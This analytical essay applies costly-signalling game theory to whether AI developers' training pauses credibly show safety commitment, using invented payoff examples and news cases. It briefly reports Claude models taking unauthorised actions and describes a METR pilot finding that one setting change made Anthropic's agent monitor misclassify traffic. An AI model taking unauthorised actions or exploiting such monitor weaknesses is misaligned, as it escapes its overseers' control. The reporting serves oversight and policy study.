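The standard account of when a costly signal separates types comes from a study of hiring. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how employers could tell good applicants from poor ones when they can't observe ability until after hiring.

In Spence's example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but each unit costs the less productive workers 1 in money and effort and the more productive ones only 0.5. The employer pays 2 to anyone who meets an education requirement and 1 to everyone else. If the requirement is between 1 and 2 units, only the more productive workers meet it, because a less productive worker would have to spend more than 1 to raise their wage by 1, while a more productive one spends less than 1. The employer then pays each worker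 what they are worth, so it has no reason to change the rule.

This works only because education costs less productive workers more. Spence points out that if it cost everyone the same, everyone would respond to the wage offer in the same way and the employer would learn nothing. Similarly, even an expensive pause is informative only if it would cost an uncommitted competitor more than a committed one.

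### How long a pause has to be

In this invented example, a developer gains 10 if its rival believes it is committed. An uncommitted developer that pauses for a month loses ground worth 2.5. A committed developer loses the same ground but values the added safety at 1.5, so its net loss is 1.

An uncommitted developer would pause for up to 4 months to be believed, and a committed one for up to 10. Suppose the rival believes any developer that pauses for at least 5 months and none that pauses for less. A committed developer then pauses and gets a payoff of 5. An uncommitted one would get −2.5 by pausing, so it carries on. Any required pause of more than 4 and up to 10 months also separates the two types. An 8-month pause would be no stronger proof of commitment than a 5-month one, but the committed developer would have to pause for 3 months longer.

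A shorter pause can still be evidence of commitment, even though an uncommitted developer could gain by copying it. Suppose the rival starts with a 20 per cent estimate that the developer is committed, and the value of being believed is proportional to that estimate, so that an estimate of 50 per cent is worth 5. A three-month pause reduces an uncommitted developer's payoff by 7.5, so copying is worthwhile only if the pause raises the estimate above 75 per cent. In equilibrium, one in twelve uncommitted developers copies the pause, and seeing it raises the rival's estimate to exactly 75 per cent. If the pause lasted one month, three quarters of them would copy it, and the estimate would rise only to 25 per cent.

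Spence notes that the calculation should also include education's other returns, such as status. A pause may likewise bring good publicity. If this adds 5 to the reward for both types, an uncommitted developer will pause for up to 6 months to be believed, so the minimum for separation rises from 4 months to 6. The maximum rises to 15 months. This assumes that only a convincing pause earns the publicity. If journalists praised any pause, however short, every developer would announce a token one, and it would again take just over 4 months to convince the rival.

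An uncommitted developer may also gain more from being believed. If the rival pauses in response, the uncommitted developer can use the time to get ahead, while a committed one gets a safer race. If belief were worth 30 to the uncommitted developer, it would pause for up to 12 months, which is longer than the committed one would accept, so no pause could separate them. A pause can separate the two types only if the value of being believed, divided by the monthly cost of pausing, is higher for the committed type. In this example, that condition fails once belief is worth 25 or more to the uncommitted type.

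### Sunk costs, tied hands and audience costs

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways to make a signal costly, sinking costs and tying hands. A leader who mobilises troops sinks costs, because the money is gone whatever happens next. A leader ties hands by arranging to suffer later for breaking a commitment. The usual penalty is an audience cost, meaning punishment by voters or other states. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. They never bluff with either kind of signal. Many real signals both sink costs and tie hands. Mobilisation costs money and also improves a state's chance of winning, and Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, found that bluffing is possible once a model includes both effects.

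Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two more classes by separating when the sender incurs the cost from whether it can avoid or recover that cost by keeping its promise. Different features of a pause belong in different classes.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does keeping the promise avoid or recover the cost? | Example in a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At once | No | Cancelling a training run and writing off the preparations |
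| Instalment | Over time | No | Losing ground each month while work is stopped |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes | Promising publicly not to start a larger model before a set date |
| Reducible | At once | Yes | Depositing money that the developer forfeits if it restarts early |

CSET applied the same four classes to AI, mostly to acts other than pauses. It counts a public commitment to test models as tying hands, a large investment in testing facilities as a sunk cost, and long-term verification of AI systems as an instalment cost. It counts investment in interpretable models as a reducible cost, because a developer pays at the start but can offset the expense later.

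A pause has usually cost very little on the day it is announced. Most of its cost comes in instalments, and Quek notes that a sender may stop paying them. In the invented example, an uncommitted developer could announce a five-month pause, convince its rival that it is committed, and restart after one month. So the rival would do better to wait until the fifth month before believing it, unless the developer would face a heavy penalty for restarting early. A developer that gives no end date hardly ties its hands, because nobody can show that it has broken its word.

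Audience costs may be a weak penalty. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that they bind leaders less when the promise is to cooperate than when it is to fight. Voters who would punish a leader for backing down before a foreign rival may not mind if the leader breaks a promise to cooperate with that rival, and experiments have found a smaller penalty or none. An AI company's shareholders might welcome an early end to a pause. Its safety researchers, or regulators who had relied on the promise, would be more likely to object.

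Yoder identifies another difference between showing resolve and showing restraint. A state that means to fight loses nothing by tying its hands, because it never expects to face the penalty for backing down. A state that wants to reassure a rival usually has to make itself more vulnerable, often to third parties as well. A developer that pauses to reassure one rival also loses ground to all the others. Even a sincere developer may therefore choose a pause too short to convince anyone.

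### Kydd's theory of reassurance

In the invented example, the developer loses the same amount each month it pauses, whatever its rival does. In a real race, much of the loss depends on whether the rival takes advantage of the pause. States face this problem in a security dilemma, where countries that only want to be safe end up in conflict because each fears the other is hostile.

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, showed that such states can reassure each other if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out Kydd's model with simple payoffs. Two states, each knowing only its own type, simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect, then do so again after seeing each other's first choice.

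| Outcome for a state | Payoff if it is benign | Payoff if it is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It defects while the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates while the other defects | −1 | −1 |

Trust, t, is the probability a state assigns to the other being benign. With only one round, a benign state would expect a payoff of 2t − (1 − t) from cooperating and t from defecting, assuming that a benign counterpart cooperates, so it would cooperate only if trust were at least 50 per cent.

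A first round with suitable stakes lets less trusting states cooperate. Suppose that trust is one third, that the two rounds matter equally, and that a state that cooperates in the first round convinces the other that it is benign. A benign state that cooperates has a one-third chance of meeting a benign counterpart and getting 2 in each round, and a two-thirds chance of meeting a hostile one and losing 1. Its expected payoff is 4/3 − 2/3 = 2/3, compared with 1/3 if it defects in the first round. A hostile state could pose as benign and betray its counterpart in the second round, but its expected payoff would be (1 + 2)/3 − 2/3 = 1/3, compared with 2/3 if it defects at once. Benign states therefore cooperate in the first round and hostile ones defect, so each state's first move reveals its type.

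Both types of state lose the same amount if the other side exploits their cooperation, but a hostile state that cooperates also gives up the gain from exploiting a cooperative counterpart, which a benign state doesn't want. Spence's condition therefore holds as long as the stakes are neither too low nor too high. If α is the importance of the first round relative to the second and t is the level of trust, hostile states will copy the signal when α is below 2t, because the second round is worth waiting for. When trust is below 50 per cent, benign states won't risk cooperating if α is above 2t/(1 − 2t). With trust at one third, the types separate when α is between 0.67 and 2.

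Kydd's most hopeful conclusion is that some suitable stakes exist however little the states trust each other. But the range becomes very narrow as trust falls. With trust at 10 per cent, α has to be between 0.20 and 0.25, and at 5 per cent between 0.100 and 0.111. Two states that misjudged the stakes slightly would miss this range. In Yoder and Haynes's laboratory tests, people with little initial trust also cooperated much less often than the model predicts.

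For developers, the stakes would be how much ground each could lose by pausing. Two developers that distrusted each other could begin with a pause long enough to deter one that wanted to exploit it, and agree to a longer pause only if both completed the first. But the model leaves out accident risk. A developer that could still suffer a disaster caused by its rival has less to protect by racing, so it might accept a longer first pause.

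### When one side may soon dominate

A state that may soon be able to do as it likes will find it harder to reassure others. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies this problem by reversing Fearon's game, so that a state tries to show that it would not use its power. This restraint concerns how the state would use powerful AI and does not require it to develop AI more slowly.

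State A, which represents the United States, is going to obtain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lasting ability to get its way against any opponent. A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A first chooses the size, m, of a costly signal. State B sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war, which would cost each side c. If B waits, A obtains its advantage and decides whether to use it to threaten B's survival. An aggressive A gains V by doing so and a restrained A gains nothing, while B loses more than c. If A leaves the advantage unused, both sides get 0, apart from the cost of any signal.

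Suppose c is 3 and V is 5. If the signal is a sunk cost, a restrained A will accept up to 3 to avoid a war. An aggressive A will accept up to 8, because being believed saves it from the war and lets it dominate B later. An aggressive A will therefore copy any signal a restrained A is willing to send, and instalment costs fail to separate the two types for the same reason.

Tied hands and reducible costs can also prevent war without separating the types. If A faces a penalty of at least 5 for using its advantage against B, even an aggressive A will leave it unused. Both types accept the penalty, so B doesn't learn whether A is aggressive, but B no longer needs to know. The types separate only if an aggressive A would rather fight a war now than leave its advantage unused, and the penalty is at least V + c, which is 8 here.

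The sunk costs in this model are the same for both types, but a pause can separate them better because a committed developer gets safety in return for the ground it loses. The pause may still fail to separate them if an uncommitted developer expects to win overwhelming power by deceiving its rival. Yoder finds a similar difficulty with rising states in general. A hostile state that expects to grow stronger has good reason to cooperate until it does, so its early cooperation is poor evidence of what it will do later.

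Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary penalties would be large enough. A state made vastly richer by AI might not notice a fine that looks enormous today, and it might no longer care what other states thought of it. As a speculative alternative, they suggest that the United States could house many of its AI chips in another jurisdiction, which could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word.

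Leaders may also change. If a restrained A becomes aggressive with probability p, Patell and Guest calculate that B should wait only if p is no more than c divided by B's loss from being dominated. With a loss of 30 and c at 3, the limit is 10 per cent. They argue that such changes can undo the result for tied hands, but this doesn't follow if the penalty exceeds V, because even an aggressive A would then keep its word. The limit matters when B relies on A's character, or when A's next leaders might value dominance at more than the penalty.

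The same limit gives some reason for optimism, because B does not have to be sure that A is restrained. If B thought there was a 12 per cent chance of being dominated, a signal that lowered its estimate to 9 per cent would be enough to prevent a war. Patell and Guest therefore think that restraint is much easier to show when B is unsure about A's intentions, or about whether such an advantage is possible.

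### Calls to pause and conditional offers

In March 2023, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, including prominent AI researchers, but no leading laboratory stopped. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced a new AI company, xAI, less than four months later. He may still have been sincere, since someone who wants a pause but expects nobody to stop may prefer to compete. But signing was about equally easy for sincere and insincere developers, so a rival could learn almost nothing from a signature about how the signer would behave.

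A public statement is more informative if other people make costly decisions because of it. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* argues that leaders who intend to cooperate can sometimes reveal that intention just by stating it, if markets make costly enough adjustments because they expect cooperation. A call for a pause would be better evidence of commitment if investors reacted by selling the company's shares.

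A conditional offer to pause, of the kind several AI executives have made, binds the sender only if others accept. Suppose an uncommitted developer would lose 6 from a joint pause and gain 1 from the publicity of offering it. It will make the offer whenever it thinks the chance of acceptance is below one in six. If five rivals must all agree, and each independently has an even chance of agreeing, the chance of acceptance is 1 in 32 and the expected loss is about 0.2. With a single rival, the expected loss would be 3, so the uncommitted developer would not make the offer. Rivals can therefore learn more from an offer that has a real chance of being accepted.

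Even an offer that reveals nothing about motives may help rivals coordinate. Kydd's game also has an equilibrium in which everyone defects in both rounds, even two benign states that would both rather cooperate. Yoder and Haynes set this equilibrium aside, partly because cooperation in the first round shows each state what to expect in the second. An offer could also help set expectations by specifying what counts as a pause and when it would begin. This matters most when stopping together and racing are both equilibria, as they can be in *Racing to Ruin*.

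The offer is less reliable if the sender gains from a rival's pause whether or not it plans to pause too. In Kydd's game, even a benign state that has decided to defect gets 1 instead of 0 if the other state cooperates, so it too has a reason to promise cooperation. A rival can test the promise without giving up much by accepting the offer on the same terms. If the sender then adds conditions, the rival learns more from that than from the original offer.

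### Can a leader or a laggard signal more?

A leader usually has more to lose by pausing, so its pause seems to be the stronger signal. Suppose again that being believed is worth 10 and that a committed developer values the safety added by a month's pause at 1.5, but that the ground lost in that month is worth 5 to a leader and only 1 to a laggard.

| Developer's position | Monthly cost if uncommitted | Monthly cost if committed | Pauses that separate |
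|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 5 | 3.5 | More than 2 months and up to about 2.9 |
| Original example | 2.5 | 1 | More than 4 months and up to 10 |
| Laggard | 1 | −0.5 (a net gain) | More than 10 months |

A committed leader can prove its commitment by pausing for a little over two months, although this uses up at least 7 of the 10 it gains by being believed. A committed laggard gains from every month it pauses, but it has to pause for more than ten months before a rival can rule out that it is uncommitted.

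These ranges apply only if the rival knows who is ahead. If it doesn't, a pause of two and a half months could come from a committed leader or from an uncommitted laggard, which would lose only 2.5 by pausing that long. To rule out the laggard, the leader would have to pause for more than ten months and lose over 35. A leader might therefore have to show how advanced its unreleased models are before its pause could prove its commitment, and this could spur on a rival that discovered it was close behind.

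The table may also overstate how much a laggard's pause reveals. If only the winner's technology can cause an accident, a developer that is going to lose does not directly improve safety by stopping. Committed and uncommitted developers in that position then lose the same amount by pausing, so the rival cannot infer commitment from the pause.

A laggard that cannot win may still have a reason to pause. It will lose whether it continues or stops, but if it stops, the leader has less reason to hurry and may take more care. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that is 0.2 ahead of a rival with an enmity of 1 chooses only 20 per cent of full safety when both know their positions. If the rival credibly gave up, the leader could choose full safety and still win. The leader doesn't have to believe the laggard is committed, because a rival that stopped out of weakness is no longer a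 threat either.

The argument holds only if the laggard is convinced that it can't catch up, prefers the leader's victory to a disaster, and expects little from finishing second. The leader must be able to see that the laggard has stopped, be far enough ahead to respond if the laggard restarts, and think that extra time would make its own work safer. If there are several laggards, all of them must stop.

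These conditions are hard to bring about deliberately. A laggard that believes it still has a chance may pretend to stop, hoping the leader will slow down, so the leader has reason to doubt even a genuine pause. The leader could try to widen its lead until its rivals gave up hope, but if they kept racing, the leader would have made the race more dangerous for everyone.

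## What else could explain a pause?

A developer may pause even if it is neither committed to restraint nor trying to appear committed. Its latest training run may have failed, or a regulator may have told it to stop. An observer who considers only sincere developers and imitators will misread such pauses.

Each explanation predicts something besides the pause itself.

| Explanation | What else an observer should see | What would count against it |
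|---|---|---|
| A failed or disappointing training run | Researchers rework the training method, the next model is late, and rivals that use similar methods have similar trouble | A much stronger model soon afterwards, with no change of method |
| A shortage of computing power | Outages, usage limits, higher prices and a search for more capacity; work resumes when new chips arrive | The developer leaves chips idle or gives them to safety work |
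| Fear of theft | Staff move to security, fewer people have access to models, and work resumes on better-protected machines | Security stays as it was |
| Legal pressure | A lawsuit, an order or a deadline; other developers under the same law stop too | The developer also stops work that no law restricts |
| Publicity | The announcement comes just before a share sale or a product launch, and few staff change jobs | The developer stops work before telling anyone outside |
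| A bid to slow competitors | The developer lobbies for limits that would cost its rivals more than itself | It accepts limits that would cost it its own lead |
| Private evidence of danger | New monitoring, repairs to a particular flaw and warnings to other developers | Work resumes on a fixed date, whatever the tests find |

Several of these explanations can apply to the same pause. It often helps to find out where the developer's staff and chips go. A developer that is short of computing power has no chips to spare for safety work, and one whose training run has failed needs its researchers to find out why. A developer that only wants credit has no reason to reassign anybody. Like the pause itself, such evidence reveals commitment only if it is harder for an uncommitted developer to produce than for a committed one.

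### Applying the tests

In 2026, private evidence of danger prompted changes at two AI companies. After its Claude models took unauthorised actions, Anthropic paused work in some training environments while it installed real-time monitoring and strengthened its sandboxes, the closed systems in which it tests models. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams. Anthropic disclosed the pauses only afterwards, which counts against publicity as the motive but also means that rivals had no announcement to interpret at the time. OpenAI responded to its own incidents with tools meant to alert safety staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. According to Fortune (2026), the tools pause the activity automatically if staff can't resolve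 the alert in that time.

According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing means taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not waiting for a fixed period. If Toner is right, a restart date set regardless of test results is a bad sign. A published standard that outsiders could check would be better, and unlike an open-ended pause, it would still constrain the developer.

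Fear of theft is harder to tell apart from commitment. Anthropic said its November delay was partly to protect its model weights, the numbers that determine how a model works. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company set up restricted computing clusters, fixed more than 18,000 security issues and began moving over 100 more employees to safety projects. A developer determined to win would also guard its weights, so the security work reveals little about restraint. Moving staff to alignment and monitoring is better evidence of it.

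In April 2026, after Anthropic had limited its Mythos model to selected partners on the ground that it was too dangerous for the public, OpenAI offered a shortage of computing power as another explanation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) describes an OpenAI note citing an analyst's suggestion that such a shortage might have influenced the limited release. The Edge Singapore adds that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its services online, which is consistent with a shortage. OpenAI estimated its own capacity in 2025 at 1.9 gigawatts and Anthropic's at 1.4. But both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Quartz (2026), so OpenAI had its own reason to present a rival's caution as scarcity. If the shortage was real, Anthropic gave up less by limiting the release, since it couldn't have served the model to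 everyone anyway, but its stated reason could still be true.

Good publicity is valuable to companies planning to sell shares, because the sales could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, as Homeland Security Newswire notes. According to Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?*, the performance of the new, larger models should show whether they were mostly marketing. Performance can expose an exaggerated claim about what a model can do, but it can't show why the developer held the model back.

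A wish to slow competitors may be the hardest motive to test, because a developer that sincerely fears an accident has it too. Amodei's September call for a slowdown included strict limits on exports of AI chips, which would presumably burden Chinese developers more than Anthropic. But he had argued for such limits well before that, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025, so the proposal is poor evidence either way. Observers would learn more if a developer accepted a limit that let its rivals catch up.

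### Two readings of the Claude 3.5 Opus delay

In June 2024, Anthropic released a mid-sized model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and said the larger Claude 3.5 Opus would follow later that year. By October it had removed this promise from its website. In November Amodei said only that the model would arrive "at some point", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*. This was a delayed release rather than a public pause, because Anthropic never announced a halt, but outsiders still had to guess the reason.

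Bloomberg reported that month, in an article republished by NDTV, that the training run had produced disappointing results. A person familiar with the matter said the new Opus did better on tests than the old one, but not by as much as it should have, given its size and cost. The article described similar disappointments at OpenAI and Google, which is what we would expect if a shared method were running into trouble. Anthropic said it had changed the website for marketing reasons, to show only models that were already available.

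In December, by contrast, Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Scaling Laws* that Opus had performed well and that Anthropic had kept it in-house to improve Sonnet. They said Opus generated training data and helped score Sonnet's answers during training. Sonnet became much better but cost about the same to run, so releasing Opus, the more expensive model, made no economic sense.

Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* noted that both accounts could be partly true. It leaned towards disappointment, on the grounds that Anthropic would have released a dramatically better model even at a high price. Customers were already paying $75 per million output tokens (fragments of text) for the previous Opus, compared with $15 for Sonnet, and OpenAI had just introduced a $200-a-month subscription for its most powerful model. This argument depends on Anthropic having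 had enough chips to serve a large model as well as Sonnet.

In January 2025, Amodei denied that a larger or more expensive model played any part in training 3.5 Sonnet. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* took this as a denial of the story about Opus. But Amodei said Sonnet had been trained nine to twelve months earlier, which fits the version released in June 2024. Patel and colleagues were writing about the improved version released in October. The denial therefore weakens their account but doesn't clearly refute it.

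Neither account involves safety. If Anthropic had called the same delay a safety measure, outsiders would have found little in the public record to contradict it.

### Weighing three explanations at once

An observer who is unsure why a competitor announced a pause can give each explanation a probability and revise them all together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the competitor may be committed, behind in the race or seeking publicity. For each type, the observer multiplies the starting probability by the chance that this type would announce a pause. The products are 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for the committed type, 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for the type that is behind and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for the publicity seeker. Their sum is 0.41, so the probability of commitment after an announcement is 0.16/0.41, or 39 per cent.

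| | Committed | Behind | Seeking publicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Chance of announcing a pause | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Probability after an announcement | 39% | 37% | 24% |
| Chance of pausing while leading, with outside checks | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Probability after such a pause | 70% | 13% | 17% |

The announcement nearly doubles the probability that the competitor is committed, but the competitor is almost as likely to be behind as committed. A pause made while leading and checked by outsiders is much stronger evidence of commitment, even though a committed competitor makes one only half as often as it makes an announcement. These details help most in distinguishing a committed competitor from one that is behind. The committed competitor is 1.6 times as likely to announce a pause, but eight times as likely to make a checked pause while leading.

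If the observer knows that a pause lacks one or both of these features, the probability of commitment is 27 per cent, which is lower than after an announcement with no details but still higher than the original 20 per cent. A committed competitor may not be in the lead, or may not have found anyone to check its pause.

The 70 per cent figure depends heavily on how well the observer can tell who is leading. A competitor whose latest training run has failed still looks like the leader until a rival releases something better. If a competitor that was behind looked like the leader often enough to raise its chance of such a pause from 0.05 to 0.2, the probability of commitment would fall to 50 per cent.

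Theft, legal pressure and evidence of danger could each stop any type of competitor. Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance that such an event would have forced a pause whatever the competitor's type. The chances of an announcement from the three types then rise to 0.85, 0.625 and 0.4, and an announcement raises the probability of commitment from 20 per cent to only about 30 per cent. If the observer learns that a court order would have stopped any of the three, the estimate should return to 20 per cent.

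### What a rival's exit says about the project

Firms in a research race learn from one another's decisions even when they hide their results. Moscarini and Squintani (2010), in *Competitive experimentation with private information*, study two firms racing to make the same invention, where the first to succeed takes the whole prize. Each firm has a private signal about whether the project is promising, and each pays to stay in the race. Each firm sees only whether its rival is still racing and whether anyone has succeeded. Both become more pessimistic as time passes without success.

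Here, a rival's decision to stay in is good news, because it suggests that the rival's private signal was encouraging, which makes the project look more promising to both firms. In a war of attrition, the same decision is bad news, because the rival probably values the prize more and will hold out longer.

Suppose each firm's tests score the project from 0 to 10, with every score equally likely. Continuing is worthwhile as long as the two firms' scores add up to more than a threshold that rises over time. A firm with a score of 4 sees that its rival is still racing. If the rival follows the same rule, the rival's score must be above 4 and is 7 on average. The firm therefore expects the scores to total 11, and quits when the threshold reaches 11.

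Suppose the rival's score is 5. Just before the firm quits, the rival also estimates the other score at 7 on average, for a total of 12, so it stays in. When the firm quits, the rival can work out that the firm's score was exactly 4. The true total is 9, so the rival quits immediately and wishes it had left when the bar passed 9. Moscarini and Squintani call this the survivor's curse. Both firms had doubts, but each stayed in because the other had not yet quit.

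If the rival's score had been 8, the rival would have carried on, because the total of 12 was still above the bar. But it would have stopped when the bar reached 12 instead of waiting until 17. The firm that quit first would have left too early.

Two firms with different costs may therefore quit at almost the same time, whereas they would nearly always quit at different times if their signals were public. Moscarini and Squintani suggest that observers can use near-simultaneous exits to test for private information. Their example is "fifth generation" computers, which used large numbers of processors in parallel. Competing teams in Japan, the United States, Britain and Europe began programmes in the 1980s and abandoned the approach in the early 1990s. But the few machines they built had publicly failed in the market, so the teams could have given up together without learning anything from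 one another's exits.

The signals in this model concern whether a project will work, not whether it is dangerous. The same reasoning should apply to danger if the developers are building similar systems, because a bad finding by one is then bad news for all. But persistence is less reassuring when the systems may be dangerous. A firm that doubts an ordinary project saves money by quitting, while a developer that finds a danger may keep going because quitting would still leave it exposed to a rival's accident. Its rivals therefore can't safely infer from its persistence that its tests went well.

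A pause is also weaker evidence than an exit. The firms in the model can't return once they have quit, and Moscarini and Squintani doubt that competitors would notice a temporary suspension. Competitors will notice a pause that is announced, but it still suggests only that the developer found something worth a delay, not something bad enough to abandon the project.

Stopping can even be a sign of success. In *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011), two firms improve their inventions in secret, and the first to patent ends the race. A firm whose rival hasn't patented yet knows that the rival's invention is not yet valuable enough to patent. As time passes, each firm becomes more afraid of being beaten and will patent a less valuable invention. An AI developer might similarly stop training because it already has a model worth releasing, and a rival that took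 the pause as a sign of trouble would be mistaken. Hopenhayn and Squintani also find that firms patent sooner when their results are likely to leak, so a developer that fears theft may hurry instead of pausing.

### Why a rival may distrust a true warning

A developer that has found a danger could tell its rivals directly instead of leaving them to infer it. But a developer with no evidence of danger would also like to frighten its rivals. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, studies two labs that each have a private early-warning system. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

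Suppose a rival thinks a serious danger is 10 per cent likely. It expects the lab always to issue a warning if the danger is real, but also to issue one half the time if there is no danger. A warning then raises the rival's estimate only to 18 per cent, even if the lab is telling the truth. If the rival could check the evidence well enough to reduce the chance of a false warning from 50 to 5 per cent, the same warning would raise its estimate to 69 per cent.

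One of the paper's two results is that a lab can undermine trust in its evidence by disclosing only the parts that make a warning look more severe. For example, a test might give an alarm for 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of safe ones. If the lab runs this test once and reports an alarm, the rival's estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous should rise from 10 to 50 per cent. If the lab may have run ten independent tests and reported only an alarm, the estimate should rise only to about 15 per cent, because a safe model would set off at least one alarm 65 per cent of the time. A lab that ran one test will face the same doubt if its rival suspects it of running ten. The paper concludes that a warning is most credible when rivals are close to being able to verify the evidence themselves.

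The paper calls the other result a hysteresis trap, after the term for systems that stay in their old state when conditions change. Each lab waits for too high a level of risk before it acts, because it is afraid of losing its position in the race. Suppose two labs would start a safety project together at a 10 per cent risk, but neither will go first until the risk reaches 40 per cent. If evidence then shows that the risk is 30 per cent, neither lab starts the project, even if both believe the evidence.

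A warning that developers believe may even speed up the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers a "warning shot", a limited disaster that shows everyone how dangerous the technology is. Suppose a developer thinks its own system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's has a 20 per cent chance. If it would lose 100 in a catastrophe, finishing first instead of second reduces its expected loss by 10. If the warning shot convinces it that it would lose 200, finishing first reduces its expected loss by 20, so it has more reason to hurry. Two developers can both reason this way if each thinks it is the more careful one.

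According to the paper, a warning shot is likely to slow a winner-takes-all race only if it is severe enough to lead to new liability rules or agreements to share the winnings. In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, greater danger makes a firm more willing to stop first.

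## Can a rival tell that a pause is real and will last?

A rival can't rely on a developer's pause, whatever the reason for it, without some evidence that work has stopped and won't soon restart. Anthropic's November delay came with very little such evidence. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date for pretraining or will see pretraining begin, so the company's own documents are the only source for both the plan and the delay.

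### What outsiders can see

A rival can easily observe a model's release, but the release reflects work the developer did months earlier. Large data centres are also hard to hide, but satellite images show only the outside of the building, so a rival can't tell from them whether the chips inside are training a model or serving customers. Small experiments leave even fewer traces. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint, and that research needs relatively few chips.

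Outsiders know least about the models a developer uses internally. The non-profit evaluator METR studied Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. Its report, published on 5 November, described three recent unreleased models, the first of which had finished training in July, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Yet thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone who looked only at released models could have argued that the pace had not changed, apart from a jump with Mythos. Outsiders could probably miss a slowdown in the same way.

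Rivals usually learn about staff moves from the company itself, but a false claim would be risky because so many employees would know the truth. The original schedule is harder to verify, because a developer can say it had meant to start sooner, and only a dated plan from before the decision would prove that.

### How other work can make up for a halt

A developer that delays pretraining can use its chips for something else, such as small experiments or further training of existing models. Suppose a pretraining run would take 12 weeks and the developer delays it by six. If experiments during the delay show how to get the same result with a third less computing, the run takes eight weeks and finishes only two weeks late. If they halve the computing needed, the model is ready on the original date.

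Internal use of models may make up for even more. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in its own research, though it called this figure very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). A halt to pretraining does not restrict this source of progress. Anthropic restricts it by waiting 14 days before letting a new model help to improve future ones, but the rule exempts safety, security and alignment work. An evaluator could judge which work qualifies for the exemption, but Tech Trenches found no statement in Amodei's essay that anyone logs or checks which jobs use the new model.

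Moving staff can limit this substitution. Mathur reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, mainly from its pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference teams. If they stay in that work, fewer people are left to make up the lost time.

A rival could also ask for the test scores of the developer's internal models from before and after the pause, instead of tracking individual activities. The scores might show whether progress had slowed over a year, but probably not over six weeks. Even with a full year of Anthropic's scores, METR's estimate of the rate of progress ranged from 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier rate.

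### What each means of checking would catch

| Means of checking | What it could catch | How soon a rival might know | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | A run that starts early, or staff who return to capabilities work | Within days if evaluators may say so at once, otherwise at their next report | Anything outside their agreed scope |
| Securities filings | A false account of a decision | Weeks or months later | A later change of plan |
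| Whistleblowers | Almost anything that staff know | Unpredictable | Whatever staff are afraid to report |
| Satellites and power records | A large undeclared data centre | Possibly before it opens | What the chips are doing |
| Monitoring of chips at known sites | A forbidden training run | While the run is under way | Chips at undeclared sites |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that third parties verify developers' safety claims using deep, secure access to non-public information. Embedded evaluators do this from inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) proposes giving them the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments. In a March 2026 pilot, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting made the system misclassify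 the agents' traffic, which made the system much less likely to check that traffic. Someone who didn't know the company's infrastructure would probably have missed this flaw.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. They mention checking compliance with pacing commitments only as a possible later use. A six-week pause could begin and end between two quarterly reports, but an evaluator could confirm it without a detailed report by stating each week that no new pretraining run had begun. These statements would reveal almost nothing about how the company builds its models.

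Securities filings are slower, but lying in them can bring legal penalties. Even the critic at Tech Trenches believes Anthropic delayed something, because the company disclosed the delay in its share prospectus. But a company that sincerely plans a long pause and later changes its mind has not made a false statement. The investors whom the law protects may also be glad to see it restart.

Whistleblowers could reveal a secret restart quickly, but their silence is good evidence of a real pause only if they feel free to speak. Suppose a rival thinks a pause is equally likely to be real or fake. If staff would expose a fake within a month 60 per cent of the time, a month of silence lowers the chance of a fake from 50 to 29 per cent. If they would expose it only 10 per cent of the time, the chance falls only to 47 per cent.

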